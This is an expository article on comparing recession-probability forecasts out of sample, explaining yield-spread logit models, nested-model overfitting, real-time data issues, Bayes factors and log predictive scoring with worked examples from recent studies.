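# Comparing recession forecasts out of sample with log predictive likelihood, empirical Bayes factors and relative mean squared error

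## Recession probabilities, nested models and the idea of a Bayes factor

A recession forecast is usually the probability, given today's data, that the economy will be in recession in some later month. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes one based only on the gap between two interest rates. In August 2026, its *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) put the chance of a US recession in July 2027 at 15.2%.

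Two models can give very different recession probabilities on the same day. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov ran two models on bond-market data up to 15 April 2025. The simpler model put the chance of a recession starting within a year at about 51%, and adding one variable raised the estimate to 75%. Both models track past recessions well, but this is weak evidence for either, because economists choose a model's parameters to fit past recessions. A fairer test holds some months back, fits each model to the rest, and scores its forecasts for the months held back. In *Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities*, Choi, Ge and colleagues (2021) used this kind of test to ask whether a machine-learning algorithm could find a better pair of interest rates than the customary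 one. They compared every candidate with a benchmark, a simple model built on the customary pair.

### Recessions as zeros and ones

To score a recession forecast, we need to know whether a recession happened. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides this. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee lets an extreme reading on one of these criteria make up for a weak reading on another, so it counted the slump of spring 2020 as a recession even though it lasted only two months. It looks at monthly series for income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights. It does not use the newspaper rule of two consecutive quarters of falling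 GDP, which would have excluded the 2001 recession.

What the committee announces is a list of peak months and trough months. Forecasters turn the list into a recession indicator, a monthly series equal to 1 in recession and 0 otherwise. The St. Louis Fed's *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States* starts each run of ones in the month after the peak and ends it with the trough month, as the NBER itself does when it measures how long a recession lasted. Activity peaked in February 2020 and bottomed out in April, so March and April get ones. (The St. Louis Fed also offers a version that counts the peak month as well, and there the same recession is half as long again.)

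The committee announces peaks and troughs long after they occur. It took a year to announce the peak of December 2007 and 21 months to announce the trough of March 1991. The indicator is 0 for August 2026 only because the committee has not announced a peak. A later announcement could change that value, so scoring recent forecasts may have to wait. The committee has not changed the date of any peak or trough since it was created in 1978.

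Recession months are also rare. In the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, contractions between 1945 and 2020 average 10.3 months and expansions 64.2 months, so roughly one month in seven was a recession month. Forecasting "no recession" every month would have been right about 86% of the time but useless.

### The yield spread

A Treasury yield is the annual return on a loan to the US government for a given term. Plotting yields against terms gives the yield curve, which normally slopes gently upward. In most recession models, the yield spread is the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield. For October 2026, the Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* gives yields of 5.07% and 4.24%, a spread of 0.83 percentage points. When the three-month yield is higher, the spread is negative and the curve is inverted.

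Estrella (2005), in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, attributes the link between a flat or inverted yield curve and recession mainly to monetary policy. When a central bank tightens, short-term rates rise. Long-term rates rise less, because a long rate is roughly an average of the short rates that investors expect over its life, and investors expect the bank to lower rates again eventually. So the tightening that slows the economy also flattens or inverts the curve. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, adds that banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates, so a small spread reduces their margin and gives them less reason to lend. Neither explanation gives a spread of zero special significance, and Estrella acknowledges that no theory connects recessions to inversions as such.

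By Phillips's count, the spread predicted eight recessions in a row between 1969 and 2020 without a false alarm. The yield curve then inverted in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, but no recession came. The Cleveland Fed also lists two earlier false positives, an inversion in 1966 and a very flat curve in 1998.

Studies differ somewhat on how much the miss counts against the spread. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, scored forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at longer horizons. The results in Chinn (2026), *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, are less favourable. Chinn fitted a model with the spread and a short-term rate to data for 1960 to 2018 and treated any probability above 33% as a warning. If the pandemic recession is left aside as untypical,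 the model gives a warning for every recession since 1960, but it also gives a false alarm for 2024. When refitted to all the data, it still gives the false alarm, and its probabilities no longer reach 33% for the recessions of 1990-91, 2001 and 2007-09.

### From a spread to a probability

A spread can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so forecasters pass the spread through an S-shaped function. In the logit model the probability of recession in month $t+k$ is

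$$p_{t+k}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta_0+\beta S_t}}$$

where $S_t$ is the spread in month $t$, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the forecaster estimates from past data. The horizon, $k$, is the number of months between the date of the forecast and the month it is about. With a positive $\beta$, the probability rises as the spread falls. The formula is easier to read in odds, the probability of recession divided by the probability of no recession:

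$$\ln\frac{p_{t+k}}{1-p_{t+k}}=-\beta_0-\beta S_t$$

A one-point fall in the spread adds $\beta$ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. In the 12-month benchmark of Choi and colleagues, $\beta$ is 1.258, so a one-point fall multiplies the odds by about 3.5. This raises a probability of 1% to 3.4%, 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 28%, and 50% to 78%. The multiplier is constant, but its effect on the probability depends a great deal on the starting point. This is why, as Estrella notes, a half-point move hardly matters when the curve is very steep.

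The coefficient alone gives ratios of odds, but a probability also requires $\beta_0$. The New York Fed publishes both parameters of its model, a probit, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve and behaves much the same. The July 2026 spread was 0.7822 points, so the sum is −0.5333 − 0.6330 × 0.7822 = −1.028. The recession probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below that value, which is 15.2%. A flat curve would have given about 30%, and an inversion of one point about 54%.

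That forecast has a 12-month horizon and covers only July 2027. The 51% from Crump and Gospodinov is the probability that a recession starts at any time within a year. These are different events, so comparing the two numbers can't show which model is better.

### Why the larger model wins in training

A forecaster estimates the parameters on the training months and scores forecasts on the test months, which are held back from estimation. Forecasts for the test months are "out of sample". The New York Fed estimated its parameters on data from January 1959 to December 2009, so the years since then can serve as a test. Choi and colleagues put their main split between training and test months at the end of 1995.

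Estimation works through the likelihood, which is the probability a model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a model gave recession probabilities of 10%, 10% and 30% for three months, and only the third turned out to be a recession month. The likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.243. Fitting the model means searching for the parameters that make this product as large as possible over all the training months. Since a product of hundreds of fractions is minuscule, people work with its logarithm, a sum:

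$$\log L=\sum_{t}\left[\,y_t\ln p_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)\,\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the recession indicator, so each month contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

Two models are nested when the smaller is the larger with one or more parameters fixed. The benchmark uses only the difference between the ten-year and three-month yields, which forces their coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign. A larger model that gives each yield its own coefficient contains the benchmark as a special case. Its maximized likelihood on the training data is at least as high as the benchmark's, because the fit can use any parameter values available to the benchmark. This would be true even if the extra parameter had nothing to do with recessions.

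(The guarantee does need both fits to maximise the plain likelihood on the same months. The machine-learning fit in Choi and colleagues also penalises large coefficients, and in their 12-month run with training data to 2005 it averages −0.262 per training month, slightly worse than the −0.253 of the simple spread nested inside it.)

In the test months there is no such guarantee. The table gives Choi and colleagues' three-month-ahead results as the average log predictive likelihood per month, where values nearer zero are better. The percentages are the exponentials of those averages, roughly the typical probability each model assigned to what happened.

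| Model | Training months | Test months |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (difference of the two yields) | −0.333 (72%) | −0.367 (69%) |
| Separate coefficient for each yield | −0.288 (75%) | −0.458 (63%) |

Choi and colleagues attribute the reversal to estimation error, arguing that the training data determine the extra coefficient too imprecisely and this makes the forecasts worse. The fitted coefficients, 0.407 on the ten-year yield and −0.769 on the three-month yield, suggest a more specific explanation. They are equivalent to a coefficient of 0.407 on the spread plus a separate effect for the level of short-term rates. With the spread unchanged, each extra point on the three-month yield multiplies the odds of recession by about 1.4. Short-term rates were very high around the recessions of the early 1980s but near zero for much of the test period. The larger model may therefore have learned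 a real relationship from its training decades that later stopped holding, rather than just fitting noise. The test scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Larger models do not always forecast worse. In *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions*, Wright (2006) added the level of the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, to a model based on the spread. The larger model fit better and also predicted better out of sample. This enlarges the model in nearly the same way as giving each yield its own coefficient, but Wright found the opposite result on earlier data. But Estrella reports a study in which adding other indicators to the spread made out-of-sample recession forecasts worse.

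The latest candidate predictor is the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara added it after the recession forecast for 2024 did not happen. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.26 to 0.57. This gain is large, but it is measured on the data used to fit the model. It is more persuasive that the enlarged model, fitted only to data from before 2020, does not predict a recession in 2024, although Chinn and Ferrara already knew the outcome when they fitted it.

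### Two forecasters and one outcome

Suppose one forecaster gave a 60% chance of recession for a certain month and another gave 20%. A recession came. The first forecaster gave the outcome three times the probability that the second did, and this ratio, 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, is the Bayes factor. It is the number by which the outcome should multiply anyone's odds on which forecaster has the better model:

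$$\text{odds after}=\text{Bayes factor}\times\text{odds before}$$

An observer who began with even odds should now hold odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, that the first forecaster has the better model. An observer who began at 1 to 4 against the first forecaster should move to 3 to 4 and still lean, slightly, towards the second. Had no recession come, the factor would have been 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, and even odds would have become 1 to 2. Further months multiply in the same way. (A factor of 3 sits just under 3.16, the lowest of the thresholds at which the statistician Harold Jeffreys graded such evidence.)

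The same calculation applies to the two forecasts of April 2025. The NBER has not dated a recession in the twelve months that followed. The simpler model had given that outcome a probability of 49% and the other model 25%, so the factor is about 2 in favour of the simpler model. This is only one outcome, and it is provisional because the NBER's committee can take a long time to announce a peak.

When forecasters only state probabilities, no further calculation is needed. Models also have parameters, so the textbook Bayes factor averages each model's likelihood over all possible parameter values, weighted by how plausible those values seemed beforehand. A larger model has more possible parameter values that fit badly, and these lower its average, so averaging penalizes extra parameters even without held-back data. Scoring fitted models on test months is another way to guard against overfitting.

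We can compare a new model with the benchmark in the same way as the two forecasters, using a few hundred test months instead of a single outcome. We want to know whether the new model beats the benchmark on unseen months, by how much, and how sure we can be.

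## Setting up the comparison: models, benchmark and test months

Comparing recession forecasts means choosing the competing models, the months to fit them on and the months to test them on, and deciding what a forecaster could have known on each date. Choi and colleagues mostly made simple choices, so their study is easy to follow, but a few of the choices affect the scores.

### Nine yields and four models

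The data are monthly averages of nine Treasury yields, for terms of three and six months and one, two, three, five, seven, ten and twenty years. They run from June 1961 to July 2020. Not every series goes back that far, so Choi and colleagues filled the early gaps from other sources. (Until August 1981, for example, the two shortest yields are market rates on Treasury bills.)

Nine yields make 36 possible pairs. To choose one, Choi and colleagues started from a logit on all nine yields and looked for the coefficients that minimise

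$$-\log L(\beta_0,\boldsymbol\beta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{9}|\beta_i|$$

The first term is smaller when the model fits better. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, even near zero, so a yield stays out of the model unless a small move improves the log likelihood by more than λ per unit. A penalty on squared coefficients adds almost nothing near zero, so it shrinks coefficients without removing any. The size of a coefficient depends on how much its yield varies, so Choi and colleagues first rescaled all nine yields to the same standard deviation. They then raised λ by about 7% at a time until only two yields were left.

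They did this for eight horizons, from 3 to 24 months in steps of three. Each time, the two remaining yields were a long one and a short one:

- the ten-year and six-month yields at 3 and 6 months
- the customary ten-year and three-month yields at 9 months
- the seven-year and three-month yields at 12 and 15 months
- the twenty-year yield at 18, 21 and 24 months, with the three-month, six-month and one-year yield respectively

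This shortcut doesn't test all 36 pairs, so it can miss a better one. When Choi and colleagues extended the training data to 2005, the method selected the twenty-year and three-month yields for 12-month forecasts. The simple difference between those two yields fits the training months slightly worse than the customary spread, with an average log likelihood of −0.253 compared with −0.251.

The study then compares four logits, which combine two pairs of yields with two ways of using them. At 12 months they are:

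| Model | Predictors | Slopes | L1 penalty in the fit | Contains the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pair, free coefficients | 7-year and 3-month yields | 2 | Yes | No |
| Selected pair, simple spread | 7-year minus 3-month | 1 | No | No |
| Customary pair, free coefficients | 10-year and 3-month yields | 2 | No | Yes |
| Benchmark | 10-year minus 3-month | 1 | No | (is the benchmark) |

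The design is meant to separate the choice of yields from the question of whether each yield needs its own coefficient. The penalty makes this separation a little less clear because it removes seven yields but also shrinks the coefficients of the two that remain. Choi and colleagues kept those shrunken coefficients for the first model and fitted the other three without a penalty. At the nine-month horizon, the selected pair is the customary pair, so the first and third models differ only in the penalty. The coefficients are 0.926 and −1.191 with the penalty, and 1.031 and −1.295 without it. Refitting the selected pair without the penalty would have made the comparison cleaner.

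### Which models contain the benchmark

At most horizons, only the second model, the simple spread of the same pair, is nested in the first, although Choi and colleagues describe all three of the other models as nested in it.

The clear case of nesting in the table is between the third model and the benchmark. Write $l_t$ for the ten-year yield and $s_t$ for the three-month yield. The third model's index can be rearranged as

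$$\beta_l l_t+\beta_s s_t=\beta_l\,(l_t-s_t)+(\beta_l+\beta_s)\,s_t$$

The model that gives each yield its own coefficient can be rewritten with the spread and the level of short-term rates as its predictors. The coefficient on the level is then the sum of the two original coefficients. Setting this sum to zero gives the benchmark, so the larger model has exactly one extra parameter. (If the level is measured by the average of the two yields instead, its coefficient is still this sum, but the coefficient on the spread changes.) Comparing the two models therefore tests whether the level of interest rates helps to predict recessions once the spread is known.

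In the fits to 1995, the sum is −0.362 at three months, −0.179 at 12 months and −0.047 at 24 months. The logit puts a minus sign in front of the index, so a negative sum means high rates go with recessions. With the spread unchanged, an extra percentage point on short-term rates multiplies the odds of recession by about 1.4 at three months, 1.20 at 12 months and 1.05 at 24 months. At long horizons the larger model is nearly the same as the benchmark, so the two should give similar forecasts.

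Neither the benchmark nor the model with the seven-year and three-month yields is a special case of the other, because the benchmark uses the ten-year yield and this model uses the seven-year yield instead. Their forecasts may still be similar, since those two yields move closely together. Both models are special cases of the logit on all nine yields, which is not one of the four models.

A better training fit is no evidence for the larger of two nested models, because the larger model can always fit at least as well. If two models are not nested and have the same number of parameters, either could have fitted better, so a better training fit is at least weak evidence. That evidence is weaker still if one of the models was chosen as the best of 36 pairs.

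### One split or many

The main split, at the end of 1995, leaves 415 months for training, about 14% of them in recession, and 295 months for testing. The test months include the recessions of 2001, 2008-09 and 2020. Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients once and kept them fixed for the whole test period. As a check, they repeated the exercise with a split at the end of 2005, which leaves 175 test months with two recessions, and another at the end of 2015, which leaves 55 test months with one.

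The last of these periods is a weak test because the pandemic caused its only recession, and no yield curve could have predicted a pandemic. The curve did invert in 2019, so models based on the spread get credit for a warning that was probably luck.

A fixed split estimates each model once, on the training data, whereas an expanding window re-estimates it every month on all the data so far. The choice can favour one model over another. At the three-month horizon, the larger model's coefficient on the level of short-term rates is −0.362 with training data to 1995, −0.325 with data to 2005 and −0.190 with data to 2015. It roughly halved in size as years of low interest rates entered the training data. Under the fixed split, the model used the 1995 estimate until 2020. Some of its poor test score at this horizon may therefore come from the split rather than the model, and an expanding window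 would probably have given it a better score.

A fixed split is still useful because it tests whether the relationship from 1961 to 1995 continued to hold, and anyone can reproduce the result from a few published coefficients. An expanding window evaluates a whole forecasting routine, including the updating. A rolling window, which drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one, adapts faster, but recessions are too rare for it to work well. For example, a 20-year window ending in December 2007 contains two mild recessions, with a total of 16 recession months.

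Because recession months are scarce, some forecasters give them extra weight when fitting a model. Choi and colleagues tried this, in effect counting each recession month about six times so that recessions and expansions carried equal total weight. The resulting probabilities are suited to data in which half of all months are recession months, so they are too high to use without adjustment. Choi and colleagues also applied these weights to the test months. A score weighted this way is no longer the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the observed outcomes, so it can't be converted into an ordinary Bayes factor.

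### What the forecaster could have known

A model making a 12-month forecast in January 1995 can be trained only on yields from January 1994 or earlier, because outcomes are known only up to January 1995. In general, a model with horizon $k$ forecasting in month $t$ can be trained only on yields dated $t-k$ or earlier.

Choi and colleagues split their data by the month being forecast, with no such gap. Their first 12-month test forecast, for January 1996, combines yields from January 1995 with coefficients fitted to outcomes up to December 1995. This affects the first 11 of the 295 test forecasts at 12 months and the first 23 at 24 months. The harm is slight because the leaked outcomes are all expansion months from a quiet stretch of the 1990s.

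In an expanding window, the same mistake would recur at every forecast and would distort the scores most around recessions. A 12-month forecast dated December 2007 would use coefficients fitted to outcomes up to November 2008, eleven months into a recession that had not begun on the forecast date. The scores would be better than any real forecaster could achieve. Flexible models would probably gain the most, since they adjust fastest to the leaked outcomes.

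*Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, a San Francisco Fed study by Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026), forecasts whether a recession will occur at any time in the next $h$ months. It trains its models only on forecast dates for which all $h$ following months have passed. With data through May 2026, the last forecast date its six-month model can train on is November 2025.

Even this is generous, because the NBER announces recession dates late. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat 2026) lists the delays for the six recessions since 1980. The NBER announced the start of each recession between 3 and 11 months after it began, with an average delay of 6.3 months. It takes longer to announce the end of a recession, about 15 months on average by the count of Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues. Their training rule, as stated, makes no allowance for these delays.

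In *The Role of Coincident Information in Real-Time Business Cycle Forecasting*, Kuntze (2026) warns that two common shortcuts for handling the delay in NBER announcements can mislead forecasters around turning points. One is to assume a fixed delay, and the other is to assume that the economy stays in its last announced state until the NBER announces a change. In November 2008, a forecaster using the second shortcut would have labelled all eleven months of that year as expansion. Many of those months came about a year after the yield curve was inverted, so a model trained on these labels in the middle of a severe recession would have learned that inversions do not signal recessions. In November 1992, the same shortcut would have labelled 20 months of recovery as recession. Ignoring the delay and training on the final dates avoids these errors, but it inflates the scores by using information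 that nobody had at the time.

A fixed split largely avoids the problem if it falls well inside an expansion. Choi and colleagues' three splits all do, and Michaillat placed the cutoffs roughly midway between recessions for this reason.

The predictors raise a similar problem. Kuntze gives the timetable for four monthly series that track the state of the economy. In the middle of a month, a forecaster has last month's employment and industrial production, but personal income only for the month before that, and manufacturing and trade sales only for three months ago. Statistical agencies also revise many of these figures later. Treasury yields are available immediately and nobody revises them, which makes the yield study simpler than most. (One of its checks adds an index of leading indicators, and there revisions could matter.)

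Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues measured how forecast scores change when a researcher uses today's revised data instead of the data available on each forecast date. Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is higher when a model ranks months before recessions above other months. Precision is the share of warnings that a recession follows, and recall is the share of pre-recession months that get a warning. Their 12-month model using conventional economic data has a PR-AUC of 0.315 with real-time data and 0.538 with revised data. Adding surveys and news sentiment raises the real-time score to 0.382 but lowers the revised-data score to 0.388, so a researcher using revised data would have picked the model that did worse in real time.

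### The last five months of the sample

The yield study's test period ends in July 2020. The NBER announced the February 2020 peak that June, but the April trough only in July 2021. Choi and colleagues do not say how they coded May, June and July 2020, but their published results show it.

The study reports an AUC for each model. If every recession month is paired with every non-recession month, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the recession month the higher probability. The split at the end of 2015 leaves 55 test months. If March to July 2020 all count as recession, there are 5 × 50 = 250 pairs, so every AUC has to be a multiple of 0.004, or of 0.002 where there are ties. All the published values meet this condition. If only March and April counted, there would be 2 × 53 = 106 pairs, and a value of 0.996, which appears several times, would be impossible.

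The main test period has 31 recession months as the study coded them, but 28 by the final NBER dates. Anyone who repeats the study with the current recession indicator will get slightly different scores. Changing one month from recession to expansion shifts the gap between two models' summed log scores by the difference between their log odds for that month, so the ranking hardly changes if the models roughly agreed about it. Three months in 295 are unlikely to matter much, but in the 55-month test the same three months cut the number of recession months from five to two.

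### A constant forecast as a second benchmark

Beating a poor benchmark shows little about a model's quality, so it helps to add a second benchmark that doesn't use the yield curve and gives the same probability every month. The natural choice for that probability is the share of recession months in the training data, here 14%. In a logit, this constant forecast is the first benchmark with its slope set to zero. The constant therefore has no predictors, the first benchmark adds the spread, and the model with free coefficients also adds the level of rates.

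Its score needs no model at all. With 31 recession months out of 295, the average log score per month is

$$\frac{31\ln 0.14+264\ln 0.86}{295}\approx-0.342$$

The yield-spread benchmark averages −0.367 at three months, −0.342 at six, −0.289 at nine and −0.258 at twelve. It does worse than the constant at three months, equally well at six and better from nine months on. At three months, the model with free coefficients also does worse than the constant, which ignores the yield curve, so beating the benchmark would not have been a reason to use this larger model.

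The same check is useful for *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025), which tests forecasts for the 420 months from 1990 to 2024, 36 of them recession months. It reports Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the 0 or 1 outcomes (lower is better), and compares them with 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every month. That is a very easy standard to beat when recessions are rare. About 16% of the months from 1960 to 1989 were recession months, and forecasting that probability throughout the test would have scored about 0.084. The paper's main model does far better than this constant forecast at three months, scoring 0.049, but barely better at six months (0.082) and slightly worse at 12 months (0.087).

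The 12-month forecasts still rank months much better than chance, with a PR-AUC of 0.398 compared with 0.086 for random guessing. But anyone who wanted to use the probabilities themselves would need to recalibrate them first.

### How recent studies set up the comparison

Recent studies make quite different choices:

| Study | When it fits its models | Test period | Predictors | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
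| Choi and colleagues | Once, on data to 1995 | 1996 to July 2020 | Treasury yields | Log predictive likelihood, AUC |
| Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues | Every month, on data from 1980 | August 1999 to November 2025 | Over 130 economic series, plus surveys and news, mostly as known on each date | Precision, recall, PR-AUC, AUC |
| Billakanti and Shin | Every month, on data from 1960 | 1990 to 2024 | 122 economic series | PR-AUC, Brier score |
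| Kuntze | Every month, on data from 1967 | 1986 to 2021 | Term spread, other leading indicators and four monthly series as known on each date | PR-AUC, AUC |
| Michaillat | At six dates between recessions, on data from 1929 | 1978 to 2025 | Unemployment and vacancy rates | Speed and certainty of detection |

The San Francisco study is the most careful of these about what forecasters knew. It tests whether "soft" data, such as consumer surveys and news sentiment, add anything to conventional "hard" data. If a six-month probability of 25% or more counts as a warning, the soft-data model warned in 23 of the 43 months followed by a recession and gave 64 false alarms. The hard-data model warned in 17 of those months and gave 17 false alarms. One month ahead, the PR-AUC is 0.610 for hard data, 0.760 for soft data and 0.768 for both together.

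These values are hard to compare across horizons or with other studies, because the PR-AUC of a random forecast equals the share of months that count as positive. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues count a month as positive if a recession occurs at any point within the horizon, so that share rises from about 9% at one month to about 19% at twelve. Billakanti and Shin's score of 0.398 is a much larger improvement on chance than Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues' 12-month score of 0.382, because Billakanti and Shin forecast recession in a single month, which makes positive months rarer.

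Billakanti and Shin tested simplifying the predictors by replacing each economic series with a 0 or a 1, where 1 means the series is unusually weak by its own past standards. They set the cutoff using only data to 1989 and then kept it fixed, so that step used no later information. At three months, a penalised logit on these zeros and ones has a PR-AUC of 0.718, against 0.501 for the same kind of logit on the original series and 0.584 for a more flexible method based on decision trees.

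Their paper doesn't mention data vintages, NBER delays or a gap for the horizon, so the absolute scores may be too high. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable, since all of them had the same advantages, although the San Francisco results show that hindsight doesn't always help every model equally. They also tried a single predictor, the ten-year yield minus the federal funds rate. At 12 months, its 0-or-1 version reaches a PR-AUC of 0.384, close to the 0.398 from all 122 series. This supports using a yield spread as the benchmark at that horizon and suggests that a larger model may have little left to gain.

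Kuntze comes closest to the yield study's question because it uses the same benchmark, the ten-year minus three-month spread. It adds an estimate of whether the economy is in recession now, made from the four monthly series as they stood on each date. This estimate improves the forecasts at short horizons and at one year. Adding the four series directly works less well, and at longer horizons does worse than the spread alone. So the same information can help or hurt, depending on how many coefficients it adds to the model. Kuntze also notes that the ranking of the models is sensitive to which months are in the sample.

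Michaillat aims to detect recessions that have already begun rather than forecast them, but the paper's method of selecting indicators is still relevant. Michaillat builds 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancy data, of which 1,028 separate all 15 recessions since 1929 from other periods without error. To choose among these 1,028, Michaillat repeatedly held out a later episode, let 34 selection rules choose indicators using the earlier data, and scored their choices on the held-out episode. The seven rules that considered only how early an indicator gave its first warnings in the training data ranked last.

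When Michaillat simulated the whole procedure from 1978 on, its first warnings came an average of 5.2 months before the NBER's announcements. It detected all six recessions but also signaled one in 2024 that the NBER has never dated. These probabilities would do badly under a log score because the procedure gave a 0% chance of recession in the first three months of 2008, which were recession months, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

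Michaillat also acknowledges having seen the full history before designing the procedure, and no choice of split can undo that. A benchmark can benefit from hindsight too. For the customary spread, Choi and colleagues cite studies from 2005, 2006 and 2017. All were written after the 2001 recession, and the 2017 work also came after the 2008-09 recession; both recessions are in the test period. Economists knew by the early 1990s that the slope of the yield curve predicts economic activity, so the advantage may be small, but this particular pair of yields could have become customary partly because it predicted well in the test months.

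## Scoring each forecast with the log predictive likelihood

Once a forecaster has fitted the models and fixed the test months, each forecast needs a score. The log score for month $t$ is one term of the log likelihood that a forecaster maximises when fitting a logit, computed for a test month:

$$s_t=y_t\ln p_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the recession probability the model gave in advance, so the score is $\ln p_t$ in a recession month and $\ln(1-p_t)$ in any other month. The highest possible score is zero, for a forecast that was certain and right.

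Economists have scored business-cycle forecasts since the 1980s. In *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1989) scored probabilities of turning points derived from an index of leading indicators. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, Clements and Harvey (2006) used logarithmic and squared-error scores to test whether one logit model's recession probabilities add information to another's.

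### Six months scored by hand

The months in this table are invented. The forecaster grows more relaxed just before a recession starts, then recovers.

| Month | Forecast probability of recession | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No recession | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 5% | No recession | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 3 | 2% | Recession | 0.02 | −3.912 |
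| 4 | 60% | Recession | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| 5 | 80% | Recession | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 6 | 30% | No recession | 0.70 | −0.357 |

The scores sum to −5.16 and average −0.86. Five of the six forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better, with a sum of −4.16 and an average of −0.69. Month 3 accounts for three quarters of the total. If the forecaster had said 10% that month instead of 2%, the sum would have been −3.55, which is better than the constant forecast's.

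Because the score is a logarithm, the difference between two forecasts' scores depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Halving the probability lowers the score by 0.69 points, whether from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

Choi and colleagues report averages, as most studies do. The benchmark's average of −0.258 at 12 months corresponds to a sum of about −76 over 295 months. The average describes a typical month but doesn't show how many months it covers.

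### Why an honest probability does best

Suppose the true chance of recession is $q$ and the forecaster announces $p$. On average the score will be

$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression in $p$ is $(q-p)/[p(1-p)]$, which is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above $q$, so the average is highest at $p=q$. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% gives an average of −0.500, compared with −0.545 for a forecast of 10%, −0.592 for 40%, and −0.799 for 2%.

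A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper: the true probability is the only best answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The average loss from announcing $p$ instead of $q$ is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, explain, the average score on test data estimates a quantity that is higher for whichever model is closer to the truth in this sense.

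The logarithm is needed because averaging the probabilities themselves would favour forecasters who deny that recessions happen. Under that linear score, a forecaster who gave 70% to what happened would score 0.7. If the true chance of recession is 20%, an honest forecaster would score 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 on average, while one who said 0% would score 0.80.

Gneiting and Raftery found how badly the linear score can mislead in practice, using 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, with a typical spread of 2.13 millibars when the typical error was 3.30. They multiplied the spread by a factor and looked for the factor with the best score. Under the log score the best factor was 2.41, which widens the forecasts. Under the linear score it was 0.05, which makes forecasts that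 were already too narrow twenty times narrower.

The sum of a model's log scores is a log likelihood, so the difference between two models' sums leads directly to a Bayes factor. This is a better reason to use the log score for recession forecasts than the fact that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. In *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, McCutcheon credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving that no other proper score is local when there are three or more possible outcomes, and removes a technical condition from their result. But a recession forecast has only two outcomes, and the probability of recession fixes the probability of no recession, so every score is local, including the Brier score.

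### The cost of near-certainty

Under any proper score, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe, but proper scores differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Suppose many firms each cut back when the probability of recession passes their own threshold. A firm that would suffer badly in a recession might cut back at 5%, and one that would lose a lot from a needless cutback might wait for 90%. A firm with threshold $q$ loses $1-q$ in a recession it did not prepare for and $q$ if it cuts back needlessly.

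By a theorem of Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent, under mild conditions, to the total loss of such firms. The scores differ only in the number of firms at each threshold. For the Brier score, the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the log score, their density is $1/[q(1-q)]$, so about 25 times as many firms have thresholds near 1% as near 50%. This is why the log score depends so much on whether a small probability was 2% or 0.2%. Someone who would do the same thing in either case may reasonably prefer a different score.

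Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% raises its score by 0.009 if no recession comes and lowers it by 2.303 if one does. The change raises the expected score only if the true probability of a recession is below about 0.4%. Lowering the forecast to exactly zero adds another 0.001 if no recession comes, but if one does, the score is minus infinity. The sum and average of all the scores are then minus infinity too, however good the other forecasts are.

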